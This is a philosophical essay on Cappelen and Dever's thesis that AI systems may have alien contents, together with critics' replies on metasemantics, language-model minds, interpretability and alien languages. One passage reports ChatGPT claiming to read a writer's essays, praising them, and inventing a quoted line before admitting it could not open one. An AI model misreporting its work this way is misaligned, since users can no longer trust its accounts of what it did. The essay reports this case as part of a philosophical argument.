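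Alien content and alien metasemantics (an alien way of determining content) can each occur without the other. Even if Common Crawl's methods determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white", the sentence might still have its familiar content, that snow is white. The lifespan system's predicate might get its content from samples, as "gold" does, and still express a category that no human language contains.

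### The rock that says it is snowing

Once we allow alien ways of fixing content, it is hard to say what couldn't have content. In Cappelen and Dever's example, Alex announces that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth replies that nothing could make the rock say this, because it has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and belongs to no chain of speakers, and nobody could sensibly interpret it as talking about snow. Alex answers that human theories don't apply to rocks, which get their contents differently, and that a cluster of quartz crystals on the upper left of this one makes it say that it's snowing.

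Cappelen and Dever find Alex's answer unconvincing and accept that anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics must explain why it is a metasemantics at all. They compare content with a recession. Creatures without money, banks or jobs could still have a recession, perhaps through changes in how they barter. But it could not consist of them all needing haircuts, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth, which has nothing to do with haircuts. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever fixes it must be able to explain why an output is true in some situations and false in others. People react differently to different situations, and a theory can use those differences in its explanation. The crystals' positions don't change with the weather, so they provide no such differences to use.

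Suppose Alex did find a rock whose crystals changed when it snowed. The changes would be evidence of snow, but nothing would distinguish a rock that was wrong about the snow from one whose crystals had changed for another reason. Correlation is also easy to find. Eklund discusses an artificial language by Agustín Rayo in which strings of names correspond systematically to sets of possible worlds, and asks what would justify treating the strings as representations. One could match arrangements of crystals with sets of possible worlds in the same way. If such a matching were enough for representation, Alex would be right about his rock.

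Cappelen and Dever admit that their reply works only if we and the system share a notion of content, such as truth conditions. For stranger contents, they turn to meta-metasemantics and ask why certain facts determine content for humans. They suggest that the chain of uses determines whom "Aristotle" refers to because we use names to pass on information and build up knowledge about distant things that we track imperfectly. A name that referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs would be worse for that purpose. If contents have a purpose, we can ask whether anything in an AI system serves a similar one.

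Cappelen and Dever give the example of an Economic AI, designed to help guide the global economy. According to one proposal, the contents of its outputs are probability distributions over sets of strategies for certain games. Two kinds of facts would fix these contents: the simulated games the system plays internally and with other systems, and how major stock indices typically react to its outputs. Even if these facts connect the outputs with the distributions, someone might ask why the distributions count as contents.

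Cappelen and Dever answer that human contents let us assess people's actions, and their moves from one state of mind to another, as rational or irrational. The Economic AI doesn't act or revise beliefs as we do, but we can assess it by what it was designed to do, which is to guide the economy well and adjust itself to spot opportunities for doing so. The distributions count as its contents because they make the best sense of the system as something we can assess this way.

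This separates the Economic AI from the rock, which nobody designed to do anything. But we can assess many things that have no content. A farmer judges a fertiliser by the harvest without supposing that the fertiliser means anything. The case for content must therefore come from the way the Economic AI adjusts itself, but saying that it "spots" opportunities already assumes that it represents them. The example is also not very alien. Game theorists can describe a probability distribution over strategies, even if nobody ordinarily asserts one.

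### Lions and the higher levels

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Cappelen and Dever take him to mean that the lion's way of life is too different from ours, and they apply the point to what content is for. Human contents have the role they do because we perceive things, follow particular objects over time, exchange information and act on evidence. A creature that did none of this might have nothing with a similar role. Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about lions, which are like us in many of these respects, but less so about the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*.

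Cappelen and Dever think AI systems are less like us than a lion is in some ways and more like us than our pets are in others. The systems plausibly have no beliefs, appetites or fears. But people built them to do things that people do, such as telling ducks from other birds or malignant tumours from benign ones, and these shared abilities may give us a place to start. These abilities help most with systems that have familiar contents. A system that redesigns its own methods until nobody can read its output will have lost much of its resemblance to us.

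If even the purpose of content has no counterpart in an AI system, Cappelen and Dever propose going up another level. Suppose content serves to explain action and to let us assess it as rational, but a system does nothing we could call acting. We can then ask what purposes action and rational assessment serve, and whether anything in the system serves those purposes. If nothing does, we can ask what those purposes serve, and so on. Cappelen and Dever see "no in-principle limit" to how far we might have to go, although they call this a dizzying thought.

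Eklund objects to the hierarchy itself. If the facts at each level determine how the level below determines meaning, an endless hierarchy is an endless chain of dependence, and many philosophers think such chains are impossible. He suggests replacing the hierarchy with one general metasemantics, a theory of what determines the meaning of any expression in any language. Theories for English names and for a particular AI system would follow as special cases, just as a claim about ravens follows from a claim about all birds. A general claim doesn't need a more general one to make it true, so there is no regress. Eklund would count Williamson's knowledge maximization as such a general principle.

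Cappelen and Dever anticipate part of this in a footnote, where they wonder whether anything more than terminology is at stake. They also worry that a single theory could hide interesting differences between kinds of content. They may be right that the choice between a single theory and a hierarchy matters little for explaining meaning. We can explain why a chain of uses fixes the reference of "Aristotle" without explaining everything behind that explanation. The choice matters more when somebody has to decide whether a machine's output means anything. A general metasemantics, if we had one, would settle the question. The hierarchy can't show that the output is meaningless, because whenever we fail to find common ground at one level, it might still exist at the next.

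The higher levels also make it too easy to find common ground, because each step describes a purpose in broader terms, which more things fit. If the purpose of action is to keep something going in changing surroundings, a river does something similar when it cuts a new channel after a landslide blocks the old one. Alex could eventually find a description that covered both his rock and us. Cappelen and Dever say we might become convinced that talk of content doesn't apply to some systems, but they give no test for when to stop looking for common ground.

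Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues offer a more concrete test for language models in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). There are countless ways to divide a network's possible internal states into two groups, and most are arbitrary. They count a division as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in the system's computation. Researchers can check this by altering the state and seeing whether the output changes consistently, even if they don't know what the state represents. The crystals would fail, since moving them changes nothing else that the rock does. But the test concerns states inside a network, and passing it doesn't tell us what an output means. The stop-sign detector would pass for property S, although its light is about stop signs.

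A system's usefulness also doesn't establish that its outputs have content. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that an output needs certain intentions behind it to have a literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the need for intentions is one of the human details that a theory should drop. But abstracting from human details can't by itself show that this is one of the details to drop, because a system with alien contents and a useful system with no contents may both have something in common with us.

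### Harm and the right to an explanation

Cappelen and Dever end with two practical applications. One concerns the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals match ours. They adapt the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround": no AI system may injure a human being or, by inaction, allow one to come to harm. We can give a system exactly this law only if it shares our concepts of injury and harm. A system with only alien contents can't have the law as we state it, whatever words its makers type in.

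Cappelen and Dever conclude that we must settle whether a system has alien contents before we can think about alignment. This seems too strong, since people can train a dog not to bite without giving it the concept of injury. Engineers can likewise reward and penalise a system's behaviour without knowing its contents. But they can't easily tell how the system will behave in situations unlike those in training. A test for harmful intent may not help, because behaviour can fit a human category even if the processes that cause it are organised differently, as Pierucci and colleagues point out.

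Cappelen and Dever propose looking for an alien concept that is suitably related to harm. Facts about human flourishing might help fix its content, or it might play a role for the system like the one that the difference between a good and a bad life plays for us. But a law needs a closer match than a conversation does. If the nearest concept covered every interruption of normal bodily functions, it would include most injuries but also surgery under anaesthetic, and it would leave out financial ruin. A system that followed the law in these terms might prevent operations and let people lose their homes.

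The other application is the right to an explanation. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Most work on explainable AI assumes that such a system has human contents and that the task is to make them accessible. If SmartCredit had turned Lucie down for a reason with an alien content, the bank could give her the most similar human reason, but she might then try to correct something that had not counted against her. The bank could tell her that she was gloobish, which would be true but give her nothing to dispute. It could also try to teach her the category, but only if someone at the bank had learned it.

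## How have reviewers and later work responded?

Reviewers of *Making AI Intelligible* could discuss its theory of content but not the argument for alien contents, which came in a later paper. Few philosophers have written about that paper directly. Cappelen and Dever have since argued that language models have minds, which changes what they can say about alien contents.

Nikhil Mahant reviewed *Making AI Intelligible* for *The Philosophical Quarterly*. He describes Cappelen and Dever as starting from an "essential premise", that the outputs of modern AI systems seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. Their task is then to explain how the outputs come to have those contents. The premise fits SmartCredit, whose score the bank already takes to be about credit risk. It doesn't fit the later paper, in which a system might use English words for contents of its own,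 so that an output's apparent meaning is a poor guide to its actual meaning. Cappelen and Dever can keep the premise for systems built to answer human questions and drop it for the rest, which is roughly what they do when they separate AI systems with familiar contents from those with unfamiliar ones.

Mścisławski (2022), in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, praises the clarity of the case for externalism but complains that Cappelen and Dever never say what they mean by content. Their chapter on terminology does introduce notions such as aboutness and representation, and they have a reason to say little more, since they want their method to work with many theories of content. The omission matters little in Lucie's case, because almost everyone agrees that "Lucie is high risk" is about Lucie and is true or false. It would matter more for an unreadable map, where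 people dispute whether it has content at all. The later paper's discussion of what contents are for partly answers the complaint.

Mścisławski also finds hidden assumptions about what exists. For example, one passage contrasts AI systems, which people design, with human beings, whom nobody designed. He rightly calls this a very strong assumption, but Cappelen and Dever could give it up without loss. If a creator designed human beings, human thoughts might get some of their functions from that design, but SmartCredit would still get its functions from its makers and the bank.

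His complaint about method is more serious. Cappelen and Dever use Kripke's theory, then Evans's and Recanati's, then teleosemantics, and Mścisławski thinks they don't sufficiently justify the changes. They also don't say whether a theory that gives poor results has failed for good or only needs more work. He calls the effect "piecewise smooth". Part of the answer is that the theories explain different things. Kripke's concerns the property, Evans's and Recanati's concern Lucie, and teleosemantics concerns what applies the property to her. *Making AI Intelligible* also has a section on why Cappelen and Dever choose function over Kripke's and Evans's theories to explain the last of these. But a reader could still ask why they shouldn't use function to explain all three. If a prejudiced loan officer had labelled the training cases, the labels might mark the customers he disliked, while the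 bank's purpose would still concern credit risk. Kripke's theory and teleosemantics would then give the same output different contents.

One of Mścisławski's remarks does bear on alien contents, because it answers Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that if a device can be part of somebody's mind, people who rely on AI systems might come to have the systems' contents. He replies that determining the content of such an extended mind is different from understanding how it relates to the contents that people work with. A doctor might rely on the lifespan system so heavily that its factor counted as one of her contents, and still be unable to think about the factor when the system was switched off.

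### Content without the right history

Eklund doubts that Cappelen and Dever needed AI to show that existing theories of content are too narrow. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so a theory that requires one for thought implies that he has no thoughts. Eklund prefers this example because Swampman is so like us that it is hard to deny that he thinks. With an AI system, a sceptic can say that we merely find it useful to talk as if it had contents.

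The example is also a problem for the Kripkean account of SmartCredit. Suppose an electrical fault in another bank's computer produced an exact copy of SmartCredit's network. The copy would give every applicant the same score as SmartCredit, but no labelled cases would have anchored its outputs. After testing the copy, the bank could learn as much from it as from SmartCredit. The copy's function could supply the missing content, since the bank would keep it running to sort applicants. Cappelen and Dever could have offered Mścisławski this reason for having more than one theory available.

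Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, challenges the role of history more directly. He responds to an argument that a language model's words refer because of their "natural history". On that view, "water" refers to H2O, rather than an imaginary chemical that looks and tastes the same, because H2O figured in the word's history. Ostertag argues that a term's history doesn't generally ground what it refers to. He mentions Cappelen and Dever's chapter on "high risk" as an attempt to give AI systems a natural history without the human details. If he is right, the labelled cases may have caused SmartCredit to respond as it does without being what makes its output about credit risk. The dispute is about the theory of content, so the same objection would apply to an alien content that came from a system's history.

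### A mind for ChatGPT

In their 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever tried to show that an output could have content without a mind behind it. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, intentions and plans.

They think anyone can observe that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and tells you that the capital is Paris. To this starting point they add a series of connecting principles. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about the topic, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions have intentions behind them, and anything with intentions has goals. A system that can choose its answers and actions to suit its goals can reason.

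Cappelen and Dever claim only that each step is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to suppose that someone who is acting has an intention. They don't say what beliefs and intentions consist of. They infer desires from goals. They say ChatGPT wants to answer its users' questions, presumably because its makers rewarded it for doing so. They also asked the chatbot Claude whether it wanted anything else, and it listed several things, including understanding its users and correcting its mistakes. The list is weak evidence, since a system that had learned from human writing would probably produce a similar one whether or not it wanted anything.

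The obvious objection is that ChatGPT only predicts text. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is only dyed linen and cotton, but is still worth a hundred dollars. A more careful sceptic might say that text prediction explains everything ChatGPT does. They answer that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that ChatGPT understands them, and if it excludes understanding, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

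The dilemma is too quick, because a sceptic can argue that prediction explains the printed words, which were our only evidence of understanding. On this argument, we have lost our reason to think that ChatGPT understands anything, which doesn't require assuming that it understands nothing. Cappelen and Dever's comparison with people is a better reply. A complete account of the electrical activity in someone's brain might explain every word she says, but we wouldn't conclude that she understood nothing.

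Cappelen and Dever write that they are almost as confident that ChatGPT understands our questions as they are that most humans do, but that their confidence in their philosophical arguments is "orders of magnitude lower". They call the chapter on alien content the most speculative in the book.

The new position gives Cappelen and Dever another reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that AI systems lack the intentions meaning requires. Besides denying that meaning requires intentions, they can now say that language models have intentions. The new reply covers only systems that hold something like a conversation, so they still need the first one for SmartCredit.

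Stone and Stojnić, who appeal to the conventions of English rather than to a mind, give an example that counts against an alien reading of chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it would judge the essays by reading them, and it praised what she sent. When she grew suspicious and asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading every word and quoted a line about Instagram that she had never written. It later admitted that it had been unable to open one of the essays.

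Stone and Stojnić point out that we can accuse ChatGPT of making things up only if its sentences have their ordinary English meanings. If "I am reading them" expressed some constraint on probabilities that no human could grasp, nobody could call it false. A defender of the alien reading could reply that the words misled Guinzburg because of what they mean to her, whatever they mean to ChatGPT, but then the alien content would not help explain what went wrong.

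Cappelen and Dever deny that such failures are evidence that a system lacks a mind. They imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans are mindless because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. Minds differ in what they are bad at, so a test that suits human minds may be unfair to other kinds of mind.

### Davidson's objection to a language model

In their paper on alien content, Cappelen and Dever answered Davidson partly by saying that an AI system may have no beliefs or desires, in which case an interpreter can't use his method on it. Most of the chapter on alien content in their book *Going Whole Hog* comes from that paper, including this answer. They write there that the AI systems we are familiar with "have nothing like desires, and states only analogically like beliefs", although earlier in the book they argue that ChatGPT has both beliefs and desires.

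Cappelen and Dever explain that the chapter concerns AI systems in general rather than ChatGPT in particular. Their answer can work for some systems, since the program that looks for the cause of early deaths and the one that redesigns its maps may have no beliefs. But they can't use it for language models without giving up the main thesis of their book. If ChatGPT has beliefs and desires and answers most questions correctly, it is close to an ideal subject for Davidson's method.

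Their other answer to Davidson was that the method might produce no translation, because an intelligent creature might sort things into categories that match none of ours. The new view seems to help, since it gives us a reason to think ChatGPT has beliefs before we have translated all of them. But that reason depends on answers we already understand, such as the one about Paris. If all of ChatGPT's contents were alien, we could never have observed it answering a question, and the argument that it has beliefs couldn't begin.

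So the argument for ChatGPT's mind allows alien contents only alongside many human ones. Cappelen and Dever now suggest this themselves when they speak of alien components "in addition to" the familiar abilities. Davidson could accept some of these components, because he allowed for local differences between languages. He would object to the idea of a language model whose contents were all alien, and Cappelen and Dever's new view supports him on this point.

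*On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* similarly uses Davidson against another philosopher, Beatrice Fazi, who proposes that language models create coherent worlds of their own. The article questions whether the idea of an AI world separate from shared human experience makes sense. Even if it does, language models are a poor example, since they learn from human writing about the world people live in.

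The observation about Paris also conflicts with the warning that an AI system might use our words to express its own contents. In a footnote on this conflict, Cappelen and Dever say that the mere possibility of an alien meaning doesn't stop ChatGPT's answers from being plainly comprehensible. They add, however, that in the right circumstances it might no longer be plain what a system means, and we might then need a theory of what fixes its contents. They don't describe these circumstances, but one example might be two systems that exchange ordinary English sentences and then regularly do things we couldn't have predicted from them.

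A further argument in *Going Whole Hog* makes alien contents harder to explain. The philosopher John Searle distinguished the content a thought has in itself from the content a sentence derives from its users. Sceptics say that language models have only the derived kind. Cappelen and Dever reply that the content of much human thought is also derived. Alex can think that quarks come in three colours because she learned the word "quark" from people who already used it. If ChatGPT's use of the word gets its content in the same way, then ChatGPT also means quarks by "quark". An alien content would have to come from somewhere other than the words ChatGPT learned from us.

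### Neurons without a good label

Cappelen and Dever add one new piece of evidence to the chapter, a 2023 study in which Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe what hundreds of thousands of neurons (the network's small calculating units) respond to in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to certainty and confidence. That neuron did respond strongly to "evidence" and "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to "police". GPT-4's best description of another neuron was a connection with truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of what the neurons did.

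Bills and colleagues mention that a model may represent concepts for which people have no words. These might include statistical patterns that help it predict the next word, or natural groupings that people haven't discovered yet, such as a family of similar concepts from unrelated fields. Cappelen and Dever add that a neuron's content might not be a category at all, in which case researchers who assume that every neuron detects some feature would miss it.

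They call these results "some positive evidence of alien content", which is too strong. GPT-4 may have missed a good description that a person or a better model would have found. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so the content, if there is any, may belong to a group of neurons rather than to one. The odd neuron's category can be expressed in English, as "truth, skin or sun". A natural grouping that nobody had noticed would lack only a name, like a newly discovered disease. The experiment found categories that are hard to describe, but it didn't show that any of them are inexpressible.

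Cappelen and Dever raise the best objection themselves in the previous chapter. Suppose that whenever you thought about Aristotle, neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up in your brain. That wouldn't show that you were representing Argentina. They conclude that tools for inspecting a network don't yet give us reason to think that what they find are contents. They repeat the warning in a footnote to the chapter on alien content, where they say only that the results might become steps in a philosophical argument. As with the stop-sign detector, that argument would also have to connect what the network tracks to what its output means.

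Cappelen and Dever's other recent work seems to have moved towards minds like ours. Cappelen's research page, *Philosophy of AI*, lists two more papers with Dever, "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs" and "Introspective Machines". The second is about whether language models are better at self-reflection than humans.

### Which languages would be alien?

Eklund's draft is the fullest direct response to the alien-content paper. He thinks that Cappelen and Dever group together very different cases and don't ask whether the stranger ones are possible. The case about the cause of early deaths reminds him of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed by then. A language with such words might be too odd for us to learn, but they would still be predicates, so Eklund doesn't call it alien.

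Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, defines one language as alien relative to another if it differs in structure by having something extra. A language that only lacked some of our resources would therefore not be alien relative to ours, although ours would be alien relative to it. Mahant (2025), in *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's book of the same name, similarly distinguishes the alien from the unfamiliar. People can examine unfamiliar things and get used to them, but our concepts are inadequate even to describe alien ones. By this standard, the cause of early deaths is probably just unfamiliar, as are Bills and colleagues' neurons.

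This leaves languages that have no names or predicates, and languages whose sentences have no truth conditions. Eklund is unimpressed by some of the examples. Expressivists already say that parts of human speech lack truth conditions, so a language model whose sentences lacked them in the same way would not be very strange. It would be stranger if a sentence described the world, as "snow is white" does, but had something other than truth conditions. One way to understand this is through a theory on which a sentence's meaning depends on what would prove it rather than on what would make it true.

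Odd grammar isn't enough to make a language alien either. A language could contain the sentence "Socrates Plato", made up of only two names. But if its speakers had a convention that two names in a row stand for the same person, the sentence would just mean that Socrates is Plato. Eklund considers several ways of telling a real difference from a superficial one. One is to look at the proposition a sentence expresses. If all simple propositions consist of objects and their properties or relations, none of them can be alien. Another is to look at how the speaker thinks. If anyone who used "Socrates Plato" would have to think it in the form "Socrates is Plato", the language would be alien only on the surface.

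If a sentence's meaning and structure depend on the speaker's thinking, familiar sentences could also have an alien structure. Eklund discusses an argument by the philosopher Gabe Dupre, who agrees with Noam Chomsky that children learn language with the help of inborn structures specific to it. Language models lack such structures and use general learning methods to reproduce what people say. Their English sentences might then have a different structure from ours, or no linguistic structure at all. Eklund stresses that this is speculation. He thinks it may well be more reasonable to say that the sentences have the same meaning and structure whoever produces them, and he sees no reason why a general learning method couldn't master English as it is.

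Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't. That makes them possible for AI systems too, but it doesn't give us an example. He thinks we are more likely to find one in a language that an AI system develops for itself. If the system processes language as differently from us as Dupre believes, there is no reason to expect that language to have the structure of a human one.

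Cappelen and Dever would rather philosophers study today's language models, before these "aliens" have adapted to human culture and "the anthropological moment" is lost. But a language model adapts to human culture from the start of its training, because it learns from human writing. If Eklund is right about where to look, a better subject would be a system that had to invent its own means of communication, with little or no human text to copy.
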